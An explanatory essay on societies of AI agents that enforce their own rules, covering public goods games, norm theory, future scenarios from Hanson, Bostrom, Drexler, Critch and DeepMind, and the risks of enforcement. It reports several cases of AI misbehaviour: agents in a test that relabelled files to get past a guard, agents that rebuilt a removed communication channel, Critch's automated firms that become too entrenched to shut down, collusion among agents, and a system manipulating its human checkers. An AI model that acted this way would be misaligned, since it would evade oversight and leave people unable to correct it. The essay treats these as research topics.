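# Societies of AI agents that enforce their own rules: scenarios, evidence and priorities

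## What is a society of AI agents, and what is enforcement?

A society of AI agents is a lasting population in which the agents interact repeatedly and each one's behaviour depends on what the others do. Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers have begun to ask what rules such populations would follow and who would enforce them. Human groups hold together largely because their members punish one another for breaking rules, and most of the vocabulary for artificial societies comes from research on how people do this.

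An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human direction at each step. For example, a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex takes a general instruction, makes a plan, changes files, runs the program and tries something else if it fails, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, from a group of academics who catalogue these products, lists four properties that an agent must have to a significant degree: autonomy, complex goals, direct action on the world through software tools, and enough generality to handle vague instructions.

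### Many copies, many makers

A trained model is a file, and a company can run as many copies of it at once as its chips allow. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session as one agent and estimate how many agents the hardware produced over two years could support. Their estimate is tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a more efficient one. A summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the range for the most capable models at 33 to 171 million. These figures are for capacity, and demand may fall short of it. A session that never interacts with another agent is also not part of a society. Counts of agents in use are much lower. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026.

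These agents come from many companies, so no single owner can order them all to get along. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index at the end of 2025, US companies developed 21 and Chinese companies five. But most of the 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many agents with different brand names share similar underlying models. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies therefore tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so the errors do not average out.

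AI agents would meet repeatedly if businesses used them to trade with each other. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed a test in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists what that would take: contracts with a manufacturer, suppliers and a warehouse, fees to the website, and replies to complaints. If those businesses also use agents, each of these dealings is a meeting between two agents, and many of the same agents will meet again for the next month's order.

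### From interaction to institutions

It helps to build the idea up in four steps, because present systems have climbed some of them much further than others.

The first step is *interaction*. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how components can together produce system behaviour that nobody could deduce from any component alone. The standard example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading programs, far simpler than today's agents, probably made it worse by reacting to the same falling market. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough to establish how a group of interacting agents will behave.

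An *economy* adds exchange and scarce resources. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents needed energy to keep operating and had limited ways to get it. Without instructions to trade, they produced things of value, exchanged resources, lent one another temporary support and bargained over opportunities. The lack of instructions is less significant than it seems, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about trade. Still, scarcity lets an agent gain by cheating, which interaction alone does not.

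A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and whose breach they disapprove of or punish. Without disapproval or punishment, a shared pattern of behaviour is just a habit. Hadfield and Koh review studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect in German petrol stations after 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms never tried price cuts enough to learn that they are profitable, which would make the high price a habit. It would be a norm if the sellers expected high prices of one another and punished any seller that cut them. A clearer example of a norm is a group of purchasing agents that all refuse to buy from a supplier known to have broken a contract, including the agents the supplier never cheated.

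The refusal to buy is a *sanction*: a penalty or reward given to an agent because of what it did. An *enforcement institution* is a lasting arrangement that decides what counts as a breach and applies sanctions, or blocks the act, whoever the parties are. Hadfield and Koh note that medieval merchants had such arrangements before states regulated trade, keeping records of past conduct and forming clubs that could exclude cheats. The equivalent among AI agents would be a shared register of contract-breakers that every agent consults before a deal, with a procedure for adding and removing names. It would outlast any particular agent and bind newcomers who had no part in setting it up.

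### Who does the enforcing

People and their courts can act against whoever started an agent, but *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) explains why this may work badly. The victim has to find that person, who may have started the agent months earlier, and courts seldom hold people responsible for conduct they could not have foreseen. The harder a rule is to enforce, the less often anyone enforces it and the less it deters.

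The platform or company that hosts the agents can suspend an account or refuse a payment without going to court, but only on its own servers. Websites that receive visits from other companies' agents often cannot identify them. The AI Agent Index reports that only one of the 30 products it covers signed its requests cryptographically, and browser agents often ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do.

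Finally, the agents can enforce the rules themselves, by shunning an agent that cheats, warning others about it or paying into a fund that finances punishment. The debate about self-governing AI societies mainly concerns this last possibility and its mixtures with the other two. The mixtures may well be the usual case. A marketplace could leave its complaints to AI judges, or a court could rely on records that only agents keep. A human institution would then remain formally in charge while agents made most of the decisions.

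### A worked example

Economists study enforcement with the *public goods game*, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping its money, although all would gain if everyone contributed. The players in the illustration below could be people or programs. It uses the payoffs from *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which reports an experiment with 182 men at a German university.

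Four players have 20 tokens each. For each token a player puts into a common pot, all four players, including the contributor, receive 0.4 tokens. A player who contributes *c* tokens to a pot that totals *T* therefore ends with 20 − *c* + 0.4*T*. Contributing one token loses the player 0.6 tokens on balance, while the group receives 1.6. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the token, whatever the others do.

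If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 and pays each player 24. The free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. If nobody contributes, each player ends with the original 20.

Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* reports an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which a player could give up one unit of money to take three from another player. Contributions rose from round to round with this option and fell without it. In the example here, the free-rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing (44 instead of 32). If players can punish at the same ratio, four tokens spent on punishment cancel that gain and five turn it into a loss.

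| What happens | Free-rider | Contributor who does not punish | Contributor who pays for all the punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four contribute | – | 32 | – |
| One free-rides, no punishment | 44 | 24 | – |
| One free-rides, 4 tokens of punishment | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| One free-rides, 5 tokens of punishment | 29 | 24 | 19 |

The last row shows a new problem. The player who enforced the rule ends with 19 tokens, the lowest total of any player and less than it would have had if nobody had contributed. The two contributors who didn't enforce the rule each have 24. Splitting the cost of enforcement among the three contributors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since each is still better off if the other two pay.

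Repeating the game helps somewhat. Suppose the punished player contributes in the next round. Each of the other three then earns 32 instead of 24, so the punisher gains 8 after giving up 5 to punish. But the two onlookers also gain 8 without giving up anything. And in a population of millions, an agent that gives up earnings to reform a stranger may never meet that stranger again.

### Who pays to punish?

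Researchers call this the *second-order free-rider problem*. Punishment is itself a public good, so those who contribute to the pot but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* points out that retaliation can make the problem worse, because a player who punishes in person may become a target.

One solution is to pay someone in advance to enforce the rules. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let groups of five choose between punishing free-riders individually, after seeing who had contributed, and paying a fixed tax beforehand for a "police" that fined every free-rider. The tax was due even if there was nobody to fine. When the police was the only form of punishment available, few players paid for it until the experimenters added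 a rule that players who contributed but did not pay for punishment would receive the same fine as free-riders. With both kinds of punishment available and the new rule in force, most of the group chose the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds.

Where the police was the only option, the new rule cut average earnings by about a third, though the size of the loss depends on prices the experimenters chose. Traulsen and colleagues calculate that their players would have done better to switch to individual punishment. But a player who left alone would have earned less, because the others' taxes would have paid for the fine. The experiment therefore shows that an institution can be stable and still be bad for all its members, but it doesn't show groups inventing one, because the experimenters supplied both the police and the rule that sustained it.

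Other designs pay for punishment differently. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which one leader could punish using money that followers chose to pool. Scale is a harder problem. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in earlier mathematical models, tax-funded punishment rarely got started in very large populations. In the paper's own model, a fund that rewards both cooperation and paying for punishment can get such punishment started. If these models apply to AI agents, a large society of them would not develop a police force merely because it would benefit from one.

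### Hadfield's account of norms

The game assumes that everyone agrees on what deserves punishment. While most theories of norms focus on why people obey, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a theory of why ordinary people punish and how they come to punish the same things. If both happen, people obey out of self-interest. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay restates this theory.

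Punishment in their sense mostly takes mild forms, such as mockery, criticism, refusal to cooperate and expulsion from the group. It comes from third parties, who were not wronged themselves and who act on a shared standard. A victim who responds based on their own view of right and wrong is only retaliating. States have not replaced this kind of punishment. Companies still stop dealing with firms that break contracts, and even a formal legal system fails if police will not make arrests and officials will not obey court orders.

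The shared standard comes from what the theory calls a *classification institution*, which sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable. Suppose a supplier delivers two days late. If half its customers consider that a breach and stop buying while the rest continue, the sanction is weak and the next supplier learns little. If a source that everybody recognises has declared two days late to be a breach, all the customers can act together and the supplier can foresee the sanction. In small groups, the classification can remain implicit in custom and talk. As groups grow and their members differ more, ambiguous cases multiply and create what Hadfield calls a "demand for law", the need for an identifiable authority to settle them. People will help enforce that authority's rulings only if the rulings are reasonably stable, general, clear and neutral.

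It is still unclear why people punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. Humans may have an inborn taste for punishing wrongdoers. They may also punish because others would punish them for failing to, as in the experiment with the police, or to signal that they still support the order and expect it to last. The last two explanations require only that agents pursue their goals sensibly, so the essay treats the theory as applicable to AI.

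That step deserves some caution. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) argues that theories of economic organisation are based on one observed case, humans, and that human institutions depend on assumptions about their members. Several of those assumptions fail for software. A ban has little effect if the agent's owner can start another copy under a new name. Agents might also erase or falsify the records on which reputation depends. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down once they can manipulate their records. However, agents that can read each other's source code can make commitments that people cannot, and in theory this can sustain cooperation between two players who meet only once.

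### Deterrence and prevention

All the enforcement in the worked game is *deterrence*, which punishes a breach after it has happened so that breaking the rule brings no gain. Deterrence works only if somebody notices the breach, can identify the culprit and can impose a penalty that the culprit takes into account. *Prevention* makes the forbidden act impossible. In the game, software could move all 20 tokens into the pot before any player could touch them, so there would be no free-riders to punish.

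Human law relies heavily on deterrence because it cannot physically stop most offences. AI agents act through software, where it is often easy to check each action before it happens. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares telling an agent about a rule with installing a guard, a program that inspects each action the agent attempts and stops forbidden ones from taking effect. The guard depends on the accuracy of the records it consults, and in the paper's tests some agents got restricted files past one guard by relabelling them first.

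Prevention also changes the second-order problem from who will bear the burden of punishing rule-breakers to who will build the guard, maintain it and decide what it blocks. An agent that disagrees with the rule can no longer break it and accept the penalty.

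## What futures with self-governing AI agents have been described?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers began describing economies of artificial agents well before anyone could buy an AI agent. Later writers mostly build on the seven futures below or describe similar ones. The agents range from copies of human brains to automated companies to today's language-model products. Most of the seven accounts describe the trading in some detail but include much less about who would punish a cheat.

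### Copied human minds

The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest picture in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a brain emulation, made by scanning a human brain and building a computer model that responds to every situation as the original would. Connected to artificial eyes, ears and hands, an em can do more or less any job that the original person could. Hanson expected the technology within the next century or so.

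Ems sell their labour, and copying them drives down their wages. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that factories could produce ems as fast as they built the machines, so the population would grow until wages fell close to subsistence. According to a passage from the book reproduced on Econlib, subsistence for an em is roughly the full cost of its computer hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that an em earns $20 an hour and its hardware costs $2 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $18 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage is near $2.

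Hanson roughly estimates that this economy would double every month, whereas the present one takes about 15 years to double. Output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, experience most of a century in one month, and then retire because its mind had become too fragile to compete. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people.

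Everyone else loses their job. In the book's summary, humans nevertheless live comfortably on the margins of em society. Since they earn no wages, they must live on property they already own or on somebody's generosity. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects biological humans to prosper and to stay in charge of politics and business, provided the AIs are psychologically like robots. That condition is hard to meet because ems are copies of people. Hanson relies more on law that ems and humans would share.

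Force would work differently among ems than among people. Most ems would be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, casts doubt on Hanson's view that the copies would accept this. But it also points out that a copy with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a revolt. The owner of the hardware could therefore prevent revolts with almost no extra effort by limiting these resources.

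The scenario requires ems to arrive while they can still outcompete other kinds of AI for a substantial share of jobs. Before today's language models existed, Hanson argued that human-level AI would come slowly, as many separate tools. Researchers he had asked typically said that their subfields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

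### Several powers instead of one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is best known for the case in which one AI system outgrows every rival and forms a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Bostrom also considers a multipolar outcome, in which several powers with advanced AI coexist. The workers in this world may be emulations or designed AIs, and copying them lowers wages much as it does in Hanson's scenario. Bostrom compares human workers with horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful until cars and tractors replaced them. People who own capital could live very well in such a world, while those who own nothing would depend on others.

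A multipolar world might not last. The rivals could fight until one wins, or sign a treaty and create a body strong enough to enforce it, which would unite them into a single power. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is. Bostrom defines an AI as having a "superpower" only if its ability in some strategic field, such as hacking or planning, substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

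Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, warns against confusing that kind of lead with sheer ability. If five companies had systems of similar strength, each might be enormously capable by today's standards, but none would have a superpower.

### An economy of AI services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to come as a collection of services. One service translates text, another designs spacecraft, and others criticise or test the designs. Some develop new services, so the collection keeps growing. Together they can do whatever a single general AI could, although none needs goals beyond its own task. Customers, who are mostly people, buy completed tasks, and services also use other services.

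In this future, people keep control of the important decisions. Drexler concedes that competition will lead people to leave tactical decisions to machines, because anyone who waits for a human in missile defence or high-frequency trading will lose. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options for a person to choose from, so senior decision-makers would gain little by giving up their authority. For enforcement, Drexler proposes AI security services with far greater resources than any agent they police. He imagines biological and computational persons living side by side under effective law that restricts them as little as possible.

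All this assumes that customers are content with bounded services. Drexler finds the practical incentives for building open-ended agents surprisingly weak. Yet the same services would make such agents easier to build, and he admits that money-maximising agents pose particularly difficult problems. An owner who wants an income without supervising anyone would obviously want a money-maximising agent, and passing Suleyman's money-making test would require something close to one. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the doubt about incentives weakens it mainly as a description.

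### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humanity could die out without any single person or machine causing it.

In the main story, technology companies sell software that automates management. Firms that use it decide faster, so the rest must adopt it or fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and with robotic manufacturers. They become a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to win a case against the firms because competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers. By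 the time everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing something other than human welfare, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with the roles swapped. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so strict countries relax their rules or lose influence. In a fast version, automated organisations have business deals with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year three of these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories.

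All the versions end the same way because competition rewards each step, whoever takes it. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, writes in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than particular firms do. If so, shutting down one dangerous company only makes room for another. Critch wants AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalise people, and he wants less competitive pressure.

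These firms trade with one another but have hardly any law between them, and Critch says little about how they enforce their contracts. In the fast version, the three largest organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors and fortify them against each other. No human is party to this agreement, which is backed by force.

One objection is that a firm that really served its shareholders would also automate completely, join the web and produce as much as it could, but might never spend resources against their interests. If it never would, the firms' misalignment causes the disaster and competition is only the context. The stories can't be used to separate the two causes, because Critch gives the firms both rivals and opaque objectives left over from training. Competition explains more of the outcome in the version with lax and strict countries, where governments that would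 prefer tight rules can't keep them unless other countries do too. Later writing on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence without a takeover, develops that part of the argument.

### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) brings the discussion closer to existing products. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another, and sorts these economies by origin and *permeability*. Origin is whether somebody designed the economy or it arose spontaneously as people adopted agents. Permeability is how far events in the agents' economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

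| | Little permeability | High permeability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed | A closed market that a laboratory builds to test trading agents | A regulated market where agents spend their users' money |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade mostly with each other because dealing with humans is impractical | Companies release agents one by one, and the agents buy and sell wherever people do |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the bottom right-hand corner by default. At its extreme, this is the ordinary economy with AI agents in it. They assume this default more than they demonstrate it, but they explain why it would be hard to avoid. Permeability results from many people's choices, and no single actor controls it. A company that walls off its agents loses business to companies that don't, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer market. This is like the public goods game, except that companies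 contribute caution instead of tokens. Sealing the market completely would not help either, because agents that cannot affect anything outside it are useless.

The examples of trade are modest. In one, two people want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and each has an assistant that knows what else its user wants. The assistants bargain with a booking agent. One assistant gives way in return for payment from the other in a currency made for agents, which it saves for a request its user cares about more. In another example, a robot pays a second robot to do a job nearby, and a third agent sells information about whether the price is fair.

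High permeability creates two dangers. A crash like the one in 2010 could spread from the agents' markets to everyone's savings. Inequality could also grow, because a better assistant wins slightly better terms in each of a great many negotiations. Baronchelli (2026), *Who governs the swarm?*, describes some evidence for this from a week-long market at Anthropic in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. When the company assigned stronger and weaker models at random, people with the stronger model got better prices, and people with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage.

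Human law still applies in the sandbox economy, but agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reads one. The DeepMind group therefore wants people to build rules into the markets in advance, for example through auctions and verifiable credentials.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is general alone. Most safety methods instead assume that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release.

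They argue that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. This creates demand for many specialised agents, and developers compete to build systems that send each task to the right one. Agents also become specialised through the software around the model, which gives it tools and a fixed way of working. Software that improves an agent's legal research may make it worse at other tasks.

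A financial report shows how narrow skills can add up:

- Agent A divides the work and passes it on.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D runs code on the figures to analyse trends.
- Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In the example, the group produces a report that no member could produce alone. One current agent with a search tool and the ability to run code can do all of these steps, so cost is a better reason than necessity to divide them. A buyer will use agent C if its price, plus the cost of finding it, handing over the work and checking the result, is lower than the general model's price. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives these hand-over costs a large role. While they stay high, the network stays sparse and general intelligence is unlikely to emerge from it. If common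 communication standards bring them close to zero, the network could become dense faster than anyone builds safeguards.

A network of AI agents could become AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better program for distributing tasks among existing agents. It might need no central program if agents can find and buy each other's skills. The network could also include people who do narrow jobs without knowing what these contribute to, and who supply what software lacks, such as legal standing or a physical body. It might become AGI without anyone recognising this at the time.

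How such a network would be governed depends on its form. It could resemble a company, with a common goal, or a market, in which prices coordinate agents that share no goal. The philosopher Christian List, interviewed by Matija Franklin in Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, treats firms and states as agents in their own right. A court can fine a company but not a market, because a market has no single entity to receive the fine. The DeepMind paper proposes several layers of safeguards and leaves directing and checking to people, but warns that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers.

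### Unruly swarms

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) starts with a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, some out of sympathy and some for fear of a fine. The other ten sail on and return with full holds, which raises the question of how many boats will turn back next time.

Ben Bariach, who researches AI governance at Oxford, and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute expect AI agents to face the same choice without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. An "unruly swarm" is a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately. Bariach and Law expect such swarms because well-aligned agents can form a badly aligned group, and because no real environment will contain only well-aligned agents.

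*Institutional AI* (2026) compares this condition with the "state of nature" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where people live in constant strife because no common power keeps them in check. Hobbes proposed that people give up some freedom to a sovereign who could enforce the peace, rather than that they be improved one by one. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI agents and places rules and sanctions in an institution outside their code.

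The parable leaves out punishment, which human fishing communities would try. The 90 captains watched the ten boats through binoculars, so they know who broke ranks and could refuse to sell them fuel. They would need an agreed rule and someone willing to enforce it at a loss to themselves, which are the two problems that Hadfield's theory and the public goods game describe. Today's agents are also not quite as lawless as the comparison suggests, since their hosts can suspend them.

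Experiments partially support the claim about groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews a study of models that their developer had trained to follow a written set of principles. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. According to the review, none of the studies it covers shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a few hostile agents could push a population into a harmful consensus that lasted after the hostile agents stopped. This is closer to the problem of the ten boats, although the mechanism was conformity rather than profit.

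### Where the scenarios disagree

| Scenario | Agents | What they trade | Who enforces | Where people stand | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied minds | Emulated human brains | Labour | Owners of the hardware, and law | Jobless but comfortable | Emulations beat other AI at many jobs |
| Multipolar outcome | Emulations or designed AIs | Labour and capital | Rival powers or a treaty body | Secure if they own capital | No power gains a decisive lead |
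| AI services | Task-bound services | Completed tasks | People, using AI security services | In charge of strategy | Customers don't need open-ended agents |
| Production web | Automated firms | Materials, buildings, energy | No one above the firms | Well supplied, then displaced | Competition overrides owners and regulators |
| Sandbox economy | Assistants, robots, research agents | Bookings, tasks, information | Human law and built-in market rules | Clients of unequal agents | Nobody coordinates to limit permeability |
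| Patchwork AGI | Narrow agents and some people | Skills and subtasks | Market rules and human overseers | Directors, checkers or components | Specialists stay cheaper than general models |
| Unruly swarms | Agents with mixed makers and values | Deals and tasks | Nobody reliable yet | Exposed to the results | Restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage |

Whether one system will dominate depends partly on how fast the transition to advanced AI happens. Bostrom argues that a fast transition favours a single winner because a lead of a few months can be decisive, whereas the same lead would hardly matter in a transition lasting several decades. Critch thinks a fast economy could still have many competitors. In Patchwork AGI, thousands of agents could together amount to one system, so it is unclear whether to count them as one or many. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*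 (2026) cites an argument that even an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement in AI, would come from a society of agents rather than one machine.

The deeper disagreement is about who enforces the rules. Drexler and the DeepMind researchers keep people in that role and give them better tools. Critch expects human institutions to lose that role to competition. Baronchelli doubts that a single sovereign will appear, and thinks it more likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes the future with the most self-government, in which agents do all productive work and decide most of what both agents and people receive. It then examines what preferences would keep such agents looking after humans as those preferences evolve, and whether agents that punish selfishness in one another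 could preserve that care.

### What 2026 has changed

Hanson's prediction that brain emulations would arrive before human-level AI now looks wrong. Language models took on a wide range of skilled work without being built from brain scans, and an extrapolation that puts human-level AI two to four centuries away is no longer credible. His argument about wages still holds, because it depends only on cheap copying, which language models also allow.

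Recent reports support one part of the case for patchwork AGI, since groups of agents can evidently pool their abilities in ways nobody planned in detail. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Baronchelli's earlier post, *AI: the swarm is here*, discusses OpenAI's account of agents that shared discoveries, divided their labour and rebuilt a communication channel after it was removed. But these agents had one owner, so they provide little evidence about trade among cheap specialists from different companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport is more sceptical about the word "swarm". In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* he describes the standard swarm in coding products as a way to manage prompts, in which several focused requests work better than one cluttered one.

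Single models have also become more general. *Distributional AGI Safety* noted in December 2025 that most models could complete only software tasks of less than three hours. Leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the claim that broad ability must come from a network of agents, but it doesn't affect the argument from cost.

The year's evidence on Drexler's views was mixed. Companies are selling many open-ended agents, which counts against his view that such agents offer little extra value. Davenport thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to ban large swarms. In Drexler's model, people only have to choose among strategies, so it could still work if they lost some detailed oversight, but not if thousands of small decisions, each too quick for a person to review, had already determined the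 strategy.

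## How could enforcement among AI agents cause harm?

Enforcement makes agents follow a rule whatever its content. If the rule harms people, stronger enforcement makes the harm worse and harder to undo. Most writers on AI agents focus on enforcement as the cure for the kind of trouble in Bariach and Law's parable, where fishing boats lack a harbourmaster.

### Enforcement in a taxonomy of risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of interacting agents into three failure modes. *Miscoordination* means agents with the same goal fail to work together. *Conflict* means agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. *Collusion* means agents cooperate in ways people don't want, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

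Training AI agents on different conventions can be enough to cause miscoordination. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas models without this training failed in two. Enforcing a single convention would solve the problem, but two groups that each punished the other's convention would make it worse. Enforcement can likewise reduce or worsen the other failure modes.

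| Failure mode | How enforcement helps | How enforcement can harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscoordination | Agents know which convention to follow | Rival groups punish each other's conventions |
| Conflict | Cheating and aggression stop paying | Threats become believable and retaliation automatic |
| Collusion | An outside authority fines the colluders | The colluders punish any member that breaks ranks |

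Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may hold private information (*information asymmetries*), and a small change in who deals with whom may alter the behaviour of the whole group (*network effects*). *Selection pressures* favour some traits over others. Agents that adapt to one another can create runaway feedback (*destabilising dynamics*), as in the Flash Crash. *Commitment and trust* covers both the lack of credible promises and the use of credible threats. *Emergent agency* means goals or abilities that a group has but no member has alone. *Multi-agent security* concerns attacks by or on groups of agents.

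Norms, reputation and punishment appear in this scheme mostly as remedies. The main exception is commitment, which Hammond and colleagues call "dual-use" because an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat.

### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

In a hypothetical game, two agents meet repeatedly and can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns *R* = 3. If both defect, each earns *P* = 1. If only one defects, it earns *T* = 5 and the other earns *S* = 0.

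Each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The agents' patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of next round's earnings relative to this round's. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round.

- An agent that always cooperates earns *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ).
- An agent that defects now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).
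- Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *R* ≥ *T* − δ(*T* − *P*), or δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9, so the agents cooperate. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so they defect.

The formula is the same whether "cooperate" means delivering goods honestly or keeping prices high. Harm to anyone outside the game does not change the threshold, because the four payoffs cover only the players. Under the folk theorem, a general version of this result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

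In a large group, defecting against everyone would hurt the innocent too, so punishment has to target the culprit. The second-order free-rider problem then returns. Henrich and Boyd (2001) add that even if punishing brings private gains, it can become only modestly common. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) studies "moralists", who punish rule-breakers and also anyone who fails to punish them. Once moralists are common, they can keep almost any behaviour stable, including behaviour that leaves everyone worse off.

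For example, a society of agents might have a rule that every message must carry a certificate nobody reads. Attaching it costs 2 units. The other agents catch half of all breaches and fine each one 6 units, so the expected fine is 3 and every agent attaches the certificate. Reporting a breach costs 1 unit, but failing to report one also carries an expected fine of 3, so agents report breaches too. A thousand agents together waste 2,000 units a round. They spend almost nothing on enforcement because nobody breaks the rule, and an agent that stops complying alone would, on average, lose more in fines than it saves. Good records help agents catch breaches, so smaller fines can sustain such rules. If the agents caught 90% of breaches, a fine of 2.3 units would be enough.

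*Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler, 2005) gives the best reason to doubt that useless rules would last. In its model, individuals can stay out of the group and live on a fixed income from other activities. Punishers take over only if a contribution to the group, minus its cost, is worth more than that outside income. A rule that only wastes 2 units fails this test, so members would leave.

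His argument is weaker when agents must follow the useless rule to get something valuable. If an agent earns 10 units a round in a market and 3 outside it, pointless rules can reduce its earnings by up to 7 units a round before it would do better to leave. Some pointless rules may even be useful. Hammond and colleagues cite work on "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff but can help a group adapt by giving its members more information about one another.

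A wasteful rule among agents would be catastrophic for people only if three conditions held. The rule would have to damage something people depend on, for instance by forbidding agents to accept a human's correction after a deal has closed. Agents would have to be worse off leaving the group than obeying the rule, and outside authorities would have to be unable to overrule them.

### Deals against outsiders

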